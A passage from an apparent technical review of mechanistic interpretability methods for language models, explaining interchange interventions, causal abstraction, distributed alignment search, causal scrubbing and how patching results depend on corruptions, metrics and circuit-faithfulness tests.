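The model preferred the right answer whenever the patch left the position alone, even if the patch carried the wrong name, and it preferred the wrong answer whenever the patch swapped the position. The six results roughly fit a sum in which position adds or subtracts 2.31 and the name contributes 0.99, so position matters more than twice as much. Similar patches traced the position signal back to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

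"Position" could mean the place of the first "John" in the sentence, its distance from the second, or its order among the names. Lengthening the start of the sentence shifts every name by the same amount, but it left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal is unlikely to be the name's absolute place. Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions, but they had not tested this against the alternatives and listed it among the questions they most wanted answered.

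## Experiments that test what a representation stands for

Wang and colleagues distinguished a position signal from a name signal by writing prompts for which the two led to different answers. The same approach works for other representations. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the model might follow, uses it to predict the output after each patch, and checks the predictions against the model's actual outputs. A patch tested against such a prediction is called an interchange intervention. The input that the model is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the activation is called the source.

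### Predicting the result of a swap

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a network that adds three single-digit numbers, x, y and z. The network might add x and y first and then add z to the result. If so, some activation inside it should hold x + y. A researcher can test a likely site as follows:

1. Choose a base, (1, 2, 3), and a source, (4, 5, 6). Their totals are 6 and 15.
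2. Work out what the algorithm would give if it processed the base but took x + y from the source. The answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base, with the activation at the chosen site copied from the source run.
4. Check whether the network outputs 12.

Neither input adds up to 12, so this is a harder test than an ordinary patch. If the site had no influence, the network would still output 6, and if the site already held the total, the network would output 15. Random damage is unlikely to produce exactly 12.

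One successful patch isn't enough to show that the site holds x + y. Every number in this source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so a site that held y + z would also give 12 (1 + 11). Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, because x + y still predicts 12 while y + z predicts 15. The network has 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs of base and source. The x + y hypothesis has to predict the patched output correctly for every pair.

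### Causal abstraction and its score

Let A(b; V ← s) be the algorithm's output on base b when its variable V takes the value it would have on source s. Let N(b; L ← s) be the network's output on b when site L takes its activation from s. If L holds V, then for every b and s

N(b; L ← s) = A(b; V ← s)

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if this holds for all the algorithm's variables, whether the researcher patches one or several at once. The algorithm is then a simplified description of the network that stays accurate when someone intervenes on the parts it describes. In the adding example, the researcher would also have to find a site that holds z and test it in the same way.

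*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this definition to the old philosophical problem of what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. An early proposal required the system's states to map onto the computation's states, so that one sequence mirrors the other. Critics objected that far too many systems would meet this requirement. Causal abstraction also requires the system and the computation to match under interventions.

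Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested pairs for which the two sides of the equation agree. What counts as a good score depends on the task. With only two possible answers, a patch that does nothing can easily agree with the algorithm half the time, because many swaps shouldn't change the answer.

The patching score measures whether a network's output depends on a representation, which a probe cannot measure. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a network that adds three numbers, in which one unit holds x + y exactly but the output comes entirely from another unit that adds all three at once. A probe would read x + y from the first unit perfectly, but patching that unit would not change the output.

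### Logical inference in BERT

The same paper applies the method to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". An algorithm generated the correct labels by comparing matching phrases in the two sentences, such as the two objects, and combining the results step by step. Geiger and colleagues asked whether the trained model computed the same intermediate comparisons.

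They trained BERT and a recurrent network, which scored 88.5% and 46.3% respectively on new sentences. They then took 1,000 examples that the network got right. For each phrase comparison and each site where the network might store it, they ran all one million ordered pairs of these examples. Since they didn't expect a perfect match, they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted label.

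For nearly every comparison, the group found in BERT was sizeable, and the one found in the recurrent network was much smaller. The best site for the comparison between the two objects was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object phrase. This comparison could be decoded with probes at almost every site, but only a few sites passed the swap test.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. A group needed to contain only one pair for which the algorithm predicted a change of label, so many of the other successes may have been swaps that correctly left the label unchanged. Geiger and colleagues also tested each comparison separately, so the result doesn't show whether BERT combines them as the algorithm does. Finally, their training data also included the matching phrases on their own, labelled with the relation between them, which makes it less surprising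 to find the algorithm's intermediate steps in BERT. Without those extra examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%.

### Variables that share neurons

Patching a whole activation cannot separate two variables stored in the same place, and patching individual neurons works only if each variable is stored in its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* how patching individual neurons can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons.

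The network takes two inputs, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should output "true" only if both are true. It rotates the input by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a mix of both inputs. It then adds the neurons' values, subtracts 1.8 and outputs "true" if the result is positive.

With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, copying the first neuron's value across should change the answer to "true" if that neuron holds the first input. The neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source, so the patched network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26 and still answers "false". The network does represent the first input separately, but along a direction that runs across both neurons, so a researcher could wrongly conclude from this test that it doesn't. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate, and swapping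 those coordinates gives the expected answer every time.

### Distributed alignment search

In larger networks nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same 2023 paper, finds one by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a site in the network and a number of coordinates, k.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply both activations at the site by a rotation matrix R, which starts out random.
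3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's own weights never change.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then measure IIA.

If act_B is the base activation and act_A the source activation, the patched activation is

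R⁻¹(P₀ R act_B + P₁ R act_A)

Here P₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. When an algorithm has several variables, each variable has its own block of coordinates, and each block can come from a different source.

The formula is simpler when k is 1. Let v be a vector of length 1 pointing in the chosen direction, and let p_A and p_B be the lengths of the two activations along it (their dot products with v). The patch removes the base's component along v, which is p_B v, and adds the source's, p_A v:

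act_B + (p_A − p_B)v

In the two-neuron network, the direction for the first input is v = (0.94, 0.34). The base has p_B = 0 and the source has p_A = 1, so the patched activation is (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). Its values add up to 1.88, which is above 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as predicted. The patch leaves everything at right angles to v as it was in the base run, which makes it look very precise, but researchers dispute whether a direction found by training is always one the model ordinarily uses.

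Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on two trained networks. One was a small feed-forward network that receives four objects and classifies whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. The other was a version of BERT that classifies entailment between sentences differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a "not" that reverses the answer. The table gives the best IIA in the first network's first layer and in BERT's ninth. Chance is about 0.5.

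| Network | Variable in the algorithm | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Whether each pair matches | 1.00 |
| Equality | Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 |
| Equality | Which object comes first | 0.52 |
| Equality | Which object comes first, within the coordinates for "first pair matches" | 0.51 |
| BERT | Negation, and whether one word entails the other | 1.00 |
| BERT | Whether one word entails the other | 1.00 |
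| BERT | Which word is in the premise | 0.96 |
| BERT | Which word is in the premise, within the coordinates for "entails" | 0.98 |

In the equality network, the coordinates for "the first pair matches" don't identify the objects in the pair, so the network seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities. In BERT, the coordinates for "entails" split almost perfectly into one part for each word. Copying the parts for "taxi" and "car" also copies the relation between them, so the swaps succeed whether or not BERT has already computed that a taxi is a car. Without the final row, a reader would reasonably take the perfect score as proof of an entailment variable.

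These results are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, so they may somewhat overstate how well the rotation works. A stricter test is to score the rotation on pairs not used to train it, as in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025).

### How Alpaca compares prices

A researcher using DAS has to choose k, the number of coordinates, and trying every value is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step in *Interpretability at Scale* with Boundless DAS, which also learns k. Training starts with a soft boundary, where nearby coordinates mix values from the base and the source, and sharpens it until each coordinate comes wholly from one of them.

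Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, for example $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers wrote four algorithms that could each solve the task and tested the intermediate variables of each. A random rotation gives a rough baseline for each score.

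| Intermediate variable | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the price range | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The price range itself | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The first two algorithms fit much better. They are compatible, because the second only adds a variable to the first. Each variable needed about 5–10% of the activation's dimensions. The poor scores of the other two are weaker evidence, because a midpoint can take many values and may be harder to find with a rotation than a yes-or-no variable. The figures are the best across all the layers and positions tested.

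The tests on new prompts are more convincing than the peak scores. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the lower-limit check using only the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, and it reached an IIA of 0.94 there. Without further training, it scored 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. A rotation trained for both limits still scored 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and the same when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". In that last test, the match failed only near the output, in the top layers at the final token. One would expect this if Alpaca first checks the limits and only then chooses the word for its answer.

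On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the best IIA was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those prompts and narrowly misses the right answer.

### How models track characters' beliefs

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a longer chain of reasoning in a larger model, the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla then fills another with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

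Prakash and colleagues hypothesized that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order of mention, first or second, and stores the labels of the matching character and container at each drink. To answer a question, the model would use the labels of the character and container in the question to find the label of the right drink, then use that label to retrieve the word. They call each retrieval a lookback and compare the label to a pointer in a computer program, which holds the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

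To test the last retrieval, they used a base story whose answer was "coffee", the second drink. The source story used new drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order. Its answer was "tea", the first drink. They patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from the source run into the base run. If the activation there holds the answer itself, the model should switch to "tea". If it holds only a pointer to the first drink, the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

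Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore seems to replace the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56. An experimenter who recorded only whether the patch restored "tea" would have concluded that the middle layers at this token carried no useful information.

Two of the other experiments tested how the model links the drinks to the characters:

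- They took a version of the story with its two sentences in reverse order, so that "beer" came second and "coffee" first. They then copied the activation at each drink into the place of the same drink in the original, which changed the order labels but not the word. The answer flipped most reliably in layers 33–38.
- They patched the characters' and containers' tokens from a story with the opposite order. This flipped the answer in layers 20–34, but only if they held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the labels stored at the drinks changed along with the labels used to look them up, the two still matched, and the answer stayed the same. The hypothesis predicts this lack of effect.

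Prakash and colleagues also tested stories that state whether one character can see the other. Patching the visibility sentence in layers 10–23 changed the answer, as did patching the question and answer tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, patching either place alone didn't change the answer, but patching both did. They infer that a pointer at the question has to match a label at the visibility sentence, though they couldn't determine from stories with two characters exactly what information the match retrieves.

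They report that the mechanism also appears in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and on a second set of stories. All the patching experiments used stories whose questions the model answered correctly. When neither character can see the other, the model can answer by remembering who put which drink where. Patching in those stories therefore gives good evidence of how the model links characters, containers and drinks, but little evidence about whether it represents a belief differently from a fact.

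### Leaving other attributes alone

Copying everything about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris will change the model's answer about the continent from "Europe" to "Asia", but it will also change its answers about the language, country and time zone. A patch shows that an activation represents the continent in particular only if it changes the continent answer and leaves the others unchanged.

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to test whether a patch changes the target attribute and leaves others alone. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. Suppose a method is used to find the coordinates for "continent". Patching those coordinates from Tokyo into Paris should make the model complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".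 The Cause score is the share of patches that change the target attribute as predicted, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is the average of the two.

The table gives the overall scores for Llama2-7B, in per cent, on entities and on prompt wordings that were absent from the training data. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. A neuron mask selects individual neurons to swap. "Multi-task" means the training also penalised changes to other attributes.

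| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neuron mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they may look, because a method that changed nothing in a model that was always right would get 50%, with a perfect Iso score and a Cause score of zero. Only the two versions of DAS score clearly above 50% on both tests.

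Ordinary DAS trains only for the Cause score, so its training doesn't penalize side effects. When Huang and colleagues patched the coordinates DAS found for a city's continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. Using more coordinates generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Multi-task training removed many of the side effects. Language could be separated from continent, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. Since the methods train in different ways, the model itself probably stores those last two pairs together.

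### Which methods find variables best

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on several tasks and models using fixed pairs of inputs. One task is addition, where the proposed variable is whether to carry a one. The base might be 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source 30 + 47, which doesn't. If a method has found the carry variable, patching it from the source into the base should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

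Another task uses multiple-choice science questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then retrieves its letter. The position and letter play roles much like those of the pointer and the drink in the belief experiments. The table gives IIA as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
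|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS is the best method overall and that features from sparse autoencoders are no better than neurons. The second finding was disappointing because many researchers had hoped sparse autoencoders would divide activations into more meaningful parts.

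No method found a convincing carry variable in either model, even though the test left out sums the model got wrong. The models may add numbers in some other way, or store the carry in a form these methods can't find. DAS scored lower than the neuron mask on Gemma's carry variable. Choosing a set of neurons is a special case of choosing a rotation, so the lower score probably reflects the search or the number of coordinates allowed, not the limits of rotations.

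The benchmark also has a track for finding circuits. Exact patching of one connection at a time did very well on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small but poorly on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where faster approximations based on gradients did much better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the slow exact method on too few examples, and that testing connections one by one may not predict what happens when several change together.

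*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from a competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the track for finding variables. Its two methods, which used low-dimensional and non-linear projections, significantly outperformed earlier methods. But a non-linear alignment map can also match more algorithms to the same network, so a higher score from such a map isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

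### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change the value of a variable and predict a new output. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others introduced in 2022, instead tests a prediction that nothing will change. If a hypothesis correctly identifies what each activation carries, replacing an activation with any other that carries the same thing should make no difference. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it.

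In the adding network, suppose the hypothesis is that one site carries only x + y, a second carries only z, and nothing else matters. To scrub the run on (1, 2, 3), a researcher would:

1. replace the activation at the first site with one from a random input that has the same x + y, such as (0, 3, 7);
2. replace the activation at the second site with one from a random input that has the same z, such as (8, 8, 3);
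3. replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with ones from any input at all;
4. check whether the output is still 6.

If the first site also carried z and the network used it, the 7 would affect the answer. The researcher repeats this over many inputs and reports how much of the model's performance remains, where 0% is performance with everything resampled at random and 100% is the original performance.

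Causal scrubbing is stricter than the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues ran on their 26-head circuit. Their test checked whether they had found the right heads, but not whether they had described them correctly. Scrubbing also replaces activations inside the circuit. For example, a researcher who claims that a head carries only the position of the repeated name can resample the name itself.

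A vague hypothesis can pass the test easily. If the hypothesis is that every activation depends on the entire input, the researcher has nothing to resample, so performance doesn't change. A good score is therefore more informative the more the hypothesis allowed the researcher to replace. Because the score is an average, replacements that improve performance on some inputs can also offset replacements that harm it on others.

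### What high accuracy shows

Wu and colleagues argue that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% identifies a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score doesn't show that the model lacks such a structure, because the model may store the variable in a way that a rotation can't isolate, or researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm.

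Several algorithms can correctly describe the same network at different levels of detail. In the price task, an algorithm that checks one limit and one that checks both can each match the model. In BERT, the same coordinates fit both a variable for whether one word entails the other and a variable for which two words are present. IIA can rule out some candidate algorithms, but when two pass, the researcher needs either a more detailed test, like the one that split BERT's coordinates, or new inputs for which the two algorithms predict different outputs.

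The choice of inputs can also give a wrong hypothesis a perfect score. If every test of the adding network had z = 0, the hypothesis that a site holds x + y would get an IIA of 100% even if the site held the full total. Real experiments also restrict their inputs. Wu and colleagues used only price ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made errors on others, and the belief experiments and the benchmark used only questions the model got right. Their scores describe how these models reach correct answers on those kinds of prompt. When a model fails on other prompts, it may be using a different method or applying the same method badly.

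Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about what a system computes are best approached through generalisation and prediction, and one of Wu and colleagues' controls shows why. They trained Boundless DAS on a copy of LLaMA with random weights, which couldn't do the price task at all. The learned rotation reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. Its IIA fell to zero with new price ranges, added text or different answer words, whereas the rotations learned on the trained model kept nearly all of theirs.

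## How results change with the prompts, the corruption and the metric

The rotation that Wu and colleagues trained on a random copy of LLaMA seemed to perform reasonably well until they changed the prompts. Researchers have tested ordinary patching experiments in the same way, by repeating an experiment with one choice changed and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

### What a corrupted prompt can reveal

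Patching can trace only the differences between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with several corruptions of the IOI sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk ...", where the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not their pattern | Which names they are |
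| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is "John", now the first name | The answer's identity and position together |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is "John", still the second name | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name repeats | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and none repeats | All the components that matter to the task |

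Patching would detect a head that tracks only the position of the answer if the corrupted prompt is "John and Mary … Mary", but not if it is "Mary and John … Mary", although both corruptions change the answer to "John".

Patching misses components whose activations carry the same information in both runs, even when the answer changes completely. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but misses any that represent that the sentence is about a political leader or that the answer should be a country. To find the components that determine the kind of answer, an experimenter needs a different pair, such as one prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and another that asks for its country.

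Zhang and Nanda found different IOI heads in GPT-2 small depending on how they corrupted the prompt. When they changed only the second "John", they found at most one of the three name movers, the heads that copy the answer to the output. When they instead replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, they found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but none of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention.

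Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences help narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they advise varying everything the circuit supposedly handles.

### Noise or a replacement word

Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with Gaussian noise instead of writing a second prompt. To see whether the choice affected the result, Zhang and Nanda ran both methods on the same tasks. For factual recall, they made 145 pairs of equal-length prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They restored MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, several neighbouring layers at a time.

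The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but a barely noticeable one with a replacement subject. The noise peak was two to five times higher, depending on how many layers were restored together. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers produced peaks up to four times sharper than noise did, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. So an experimenter can't discount results obtained with noise by a fixed amount.

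For the IOI task, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by either adding noise or replacing it with "Mary". They patched one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. One of their metrics, KL divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those in the clean run.

| Corruption | Metric | Heads that seem to help | Heads that seem to hurt |
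|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

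Every head in the table belongs to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so no version of the experiment picked out an irrelevant head. But every version missed most of the circuit, and noise made head 0.10 look harmful when it helps. This head detects that the second "John" repeats the first. Under noise, it largely stops attending to the first "John", probably because it is in the first layer and receives the noisy embeddings directly.

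Noise also disturbs the name movers. On clean prompts, they give 58% of their attention to the right name. A replacement prompt switches the roles of the two names, and the name movers' attention switches accordingly. Under noise, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the S-inhibition heads, the normalised logit difference recovered fully after a replacement (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Noise therefore seems to damage more of the mechanism than the part under test, perhaps by producing activations unlike those the model encountered in training.

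Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but they recommend replacing words wherever a suitable substitute exists. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still produce the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

The two methods disagreed more on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17" with a later year. With probability as the metric, replacing the year picked out three heads, all of which earlier studies had found. Adding noise picked out seven heads, including only two of those three.

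### Why probability can hide harmful components

Head 11.10 lowers the score of the right name but is missing from one row of the table. Zhang and Nanda traced this to probability having a minimum of zero. After they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, less than their threshold of 0.027 for a harmful head, so it counted as having no effect.

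Replacing all three names reduced the correct name's probability to 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detectable with probability as the metric. The logit difference still revealed both, because it has no lower limit.

The choice of metric also affects which tokens seem important. In factual recall, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens. The table shows how many times larger the effect was at the last token.

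| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, patching the middle tokens has a larger effect than patching the last subject token. Meng and colleagues' emphasis on the last subject token therefore depends partly on their measuring probability instead.

The metric alone can produce most of a peak across layers. An earlier study of arithmetic divided the change in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's very sharp peak, then found that the probability in the corrupted run was usually tiny, so dividing by it magnified the differences between layers.

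### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues got their MLP results by restoring about ten neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, restoring layers together gave a peak 1.40 times as high as the summed effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15.

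Several layers may jointly produce an effect that no single layer produces. Restoring a band of adjacent layers also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, which a single-layer patch can't do. Either way, the result describes the band as a whole, so Zhang and Nanda suggest patching single layers first and widening to a band only if the single-layer effects are small.

### Estimating patches from gradients

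Exact patching takes a separate run of the model for every component and every pair of prompts. Testing every edge, or connection between two components, this way is very slow. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 80,581 edges.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, using the gradient of the metric. The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes when an activation changes slightly. Let L be the metric, c(x) the activation in the clean run and c(x′) the activation in the corrupted run. The estimated effect of patching the corrupted activation into the clean run is

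L(patched) − L(clean) ≈ (c(x′) − c(x)) · ∂L/∂c

with the gradient taken in the clean run. This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one.

That assumption can fail badly. Suppose an activation is a single number, and the metric equals it up to 1, then stays at 1. If the clean activation is 5 and the corrupted one is 0, actually patching in the corrupted value lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the formula predicts no effect. Integrated gradients refines the formula by averaging the gradient at many points between the two values. Here the average is 0.2, and 0.2 × (0 − 5) gives the correct effect, −1.

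Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compared the simple gradient estimate with exact patching in GPT-2 small. An edge's exact effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. For the gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that even circuits chosen with integrated gradients kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy on a copying task in four Pythia models. Circuits of the same size chosen with ACDC kept 79% to 99%. ACDC is an algorithm that goes through the edges one by one and removes those whose exact patch barely changes the output. The researchers attribute the gap to ranking each edge separately, which can select edges that don't connect into a working path. Gradient methods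 aren't always worse, though, as the Qwen-2.5 result in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues showed.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once researchers have chosen a set of heads or edges, they need to test it as a whole. Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by its faithfulness (it behaves like the full model), completeness (it includes everything the model uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing it could do without). The full model meets the first two criteria perfectly, so they mean little without the third. Later studies have adapted all three.

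For the IOI task, faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. To measure it, an experimenter has to run the circuit on its own and decide what to do with the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices this involves, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what to replace their activations with, and at which tokens. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all the same choices.

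### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues got their faithfulness score of 87% by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with their averages over three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from a single three-name prompt instead of an average lowered it, and so did ablating the rest of the model at every token instead of only at tokens where the circuit doesn't need a given head. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, with specific edges at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%. A circuit with such a score favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it probably lacks something that weakens this preference in the full model.

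A circuit's percentage score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or about 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt, the average was much higher and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Even without those extremes, scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual sentences.

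The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second ("Mary and John … John"). *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-2 circuits found with gradient estimates. Even a circuit found using only "Mary and John … John" sentences scored lower on those sentences (−0.12) than on sentences with the other order (0.20).

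Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from compiling a short program, so its algorithm is known. At each character, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only each character's position. Zeroing that edge destroys the position information, so the edge is essential. But replacing its activation with one from another string does nothing, because the positions are the same in both strings.

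Earlier researchers treated the edges that matter under zeroing as the correct answer when they graded three search algorithms based on replacement, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded the algorithms against the edges that matter under replacement, all three found the circuit perfectly.

An IOI circuit found with zero ablation would include the parts that make the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so it tests only what determines which name the model outputs.

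### Tests with a pass mark

A percentage doesn't tell a reader how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms the circuit.
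- Independence: with the circuit removed, the model's remaining performance should have no statistical relation to its original performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI and later-year circuits in GPT-2 small failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, and about half of those in the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

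A circuit passes when the test finds no violation, so a test that often misses violations is easy to pass. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation, so the failures are more informative than the passes.

Both GPT-2 circuits also met a much easier standard: they were more faithful than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. So they do capture something important, even though they are incomplete and include unnecessary parts.

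Judging a circuit by the damage its removal causes can be misleading. When Shi and colleagues removed either GPT-2 circuit by replacing its activations with ones from corrupted prompts, it did more harm than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they replaced the activations with zeros.

### How much a circuit varies between runs

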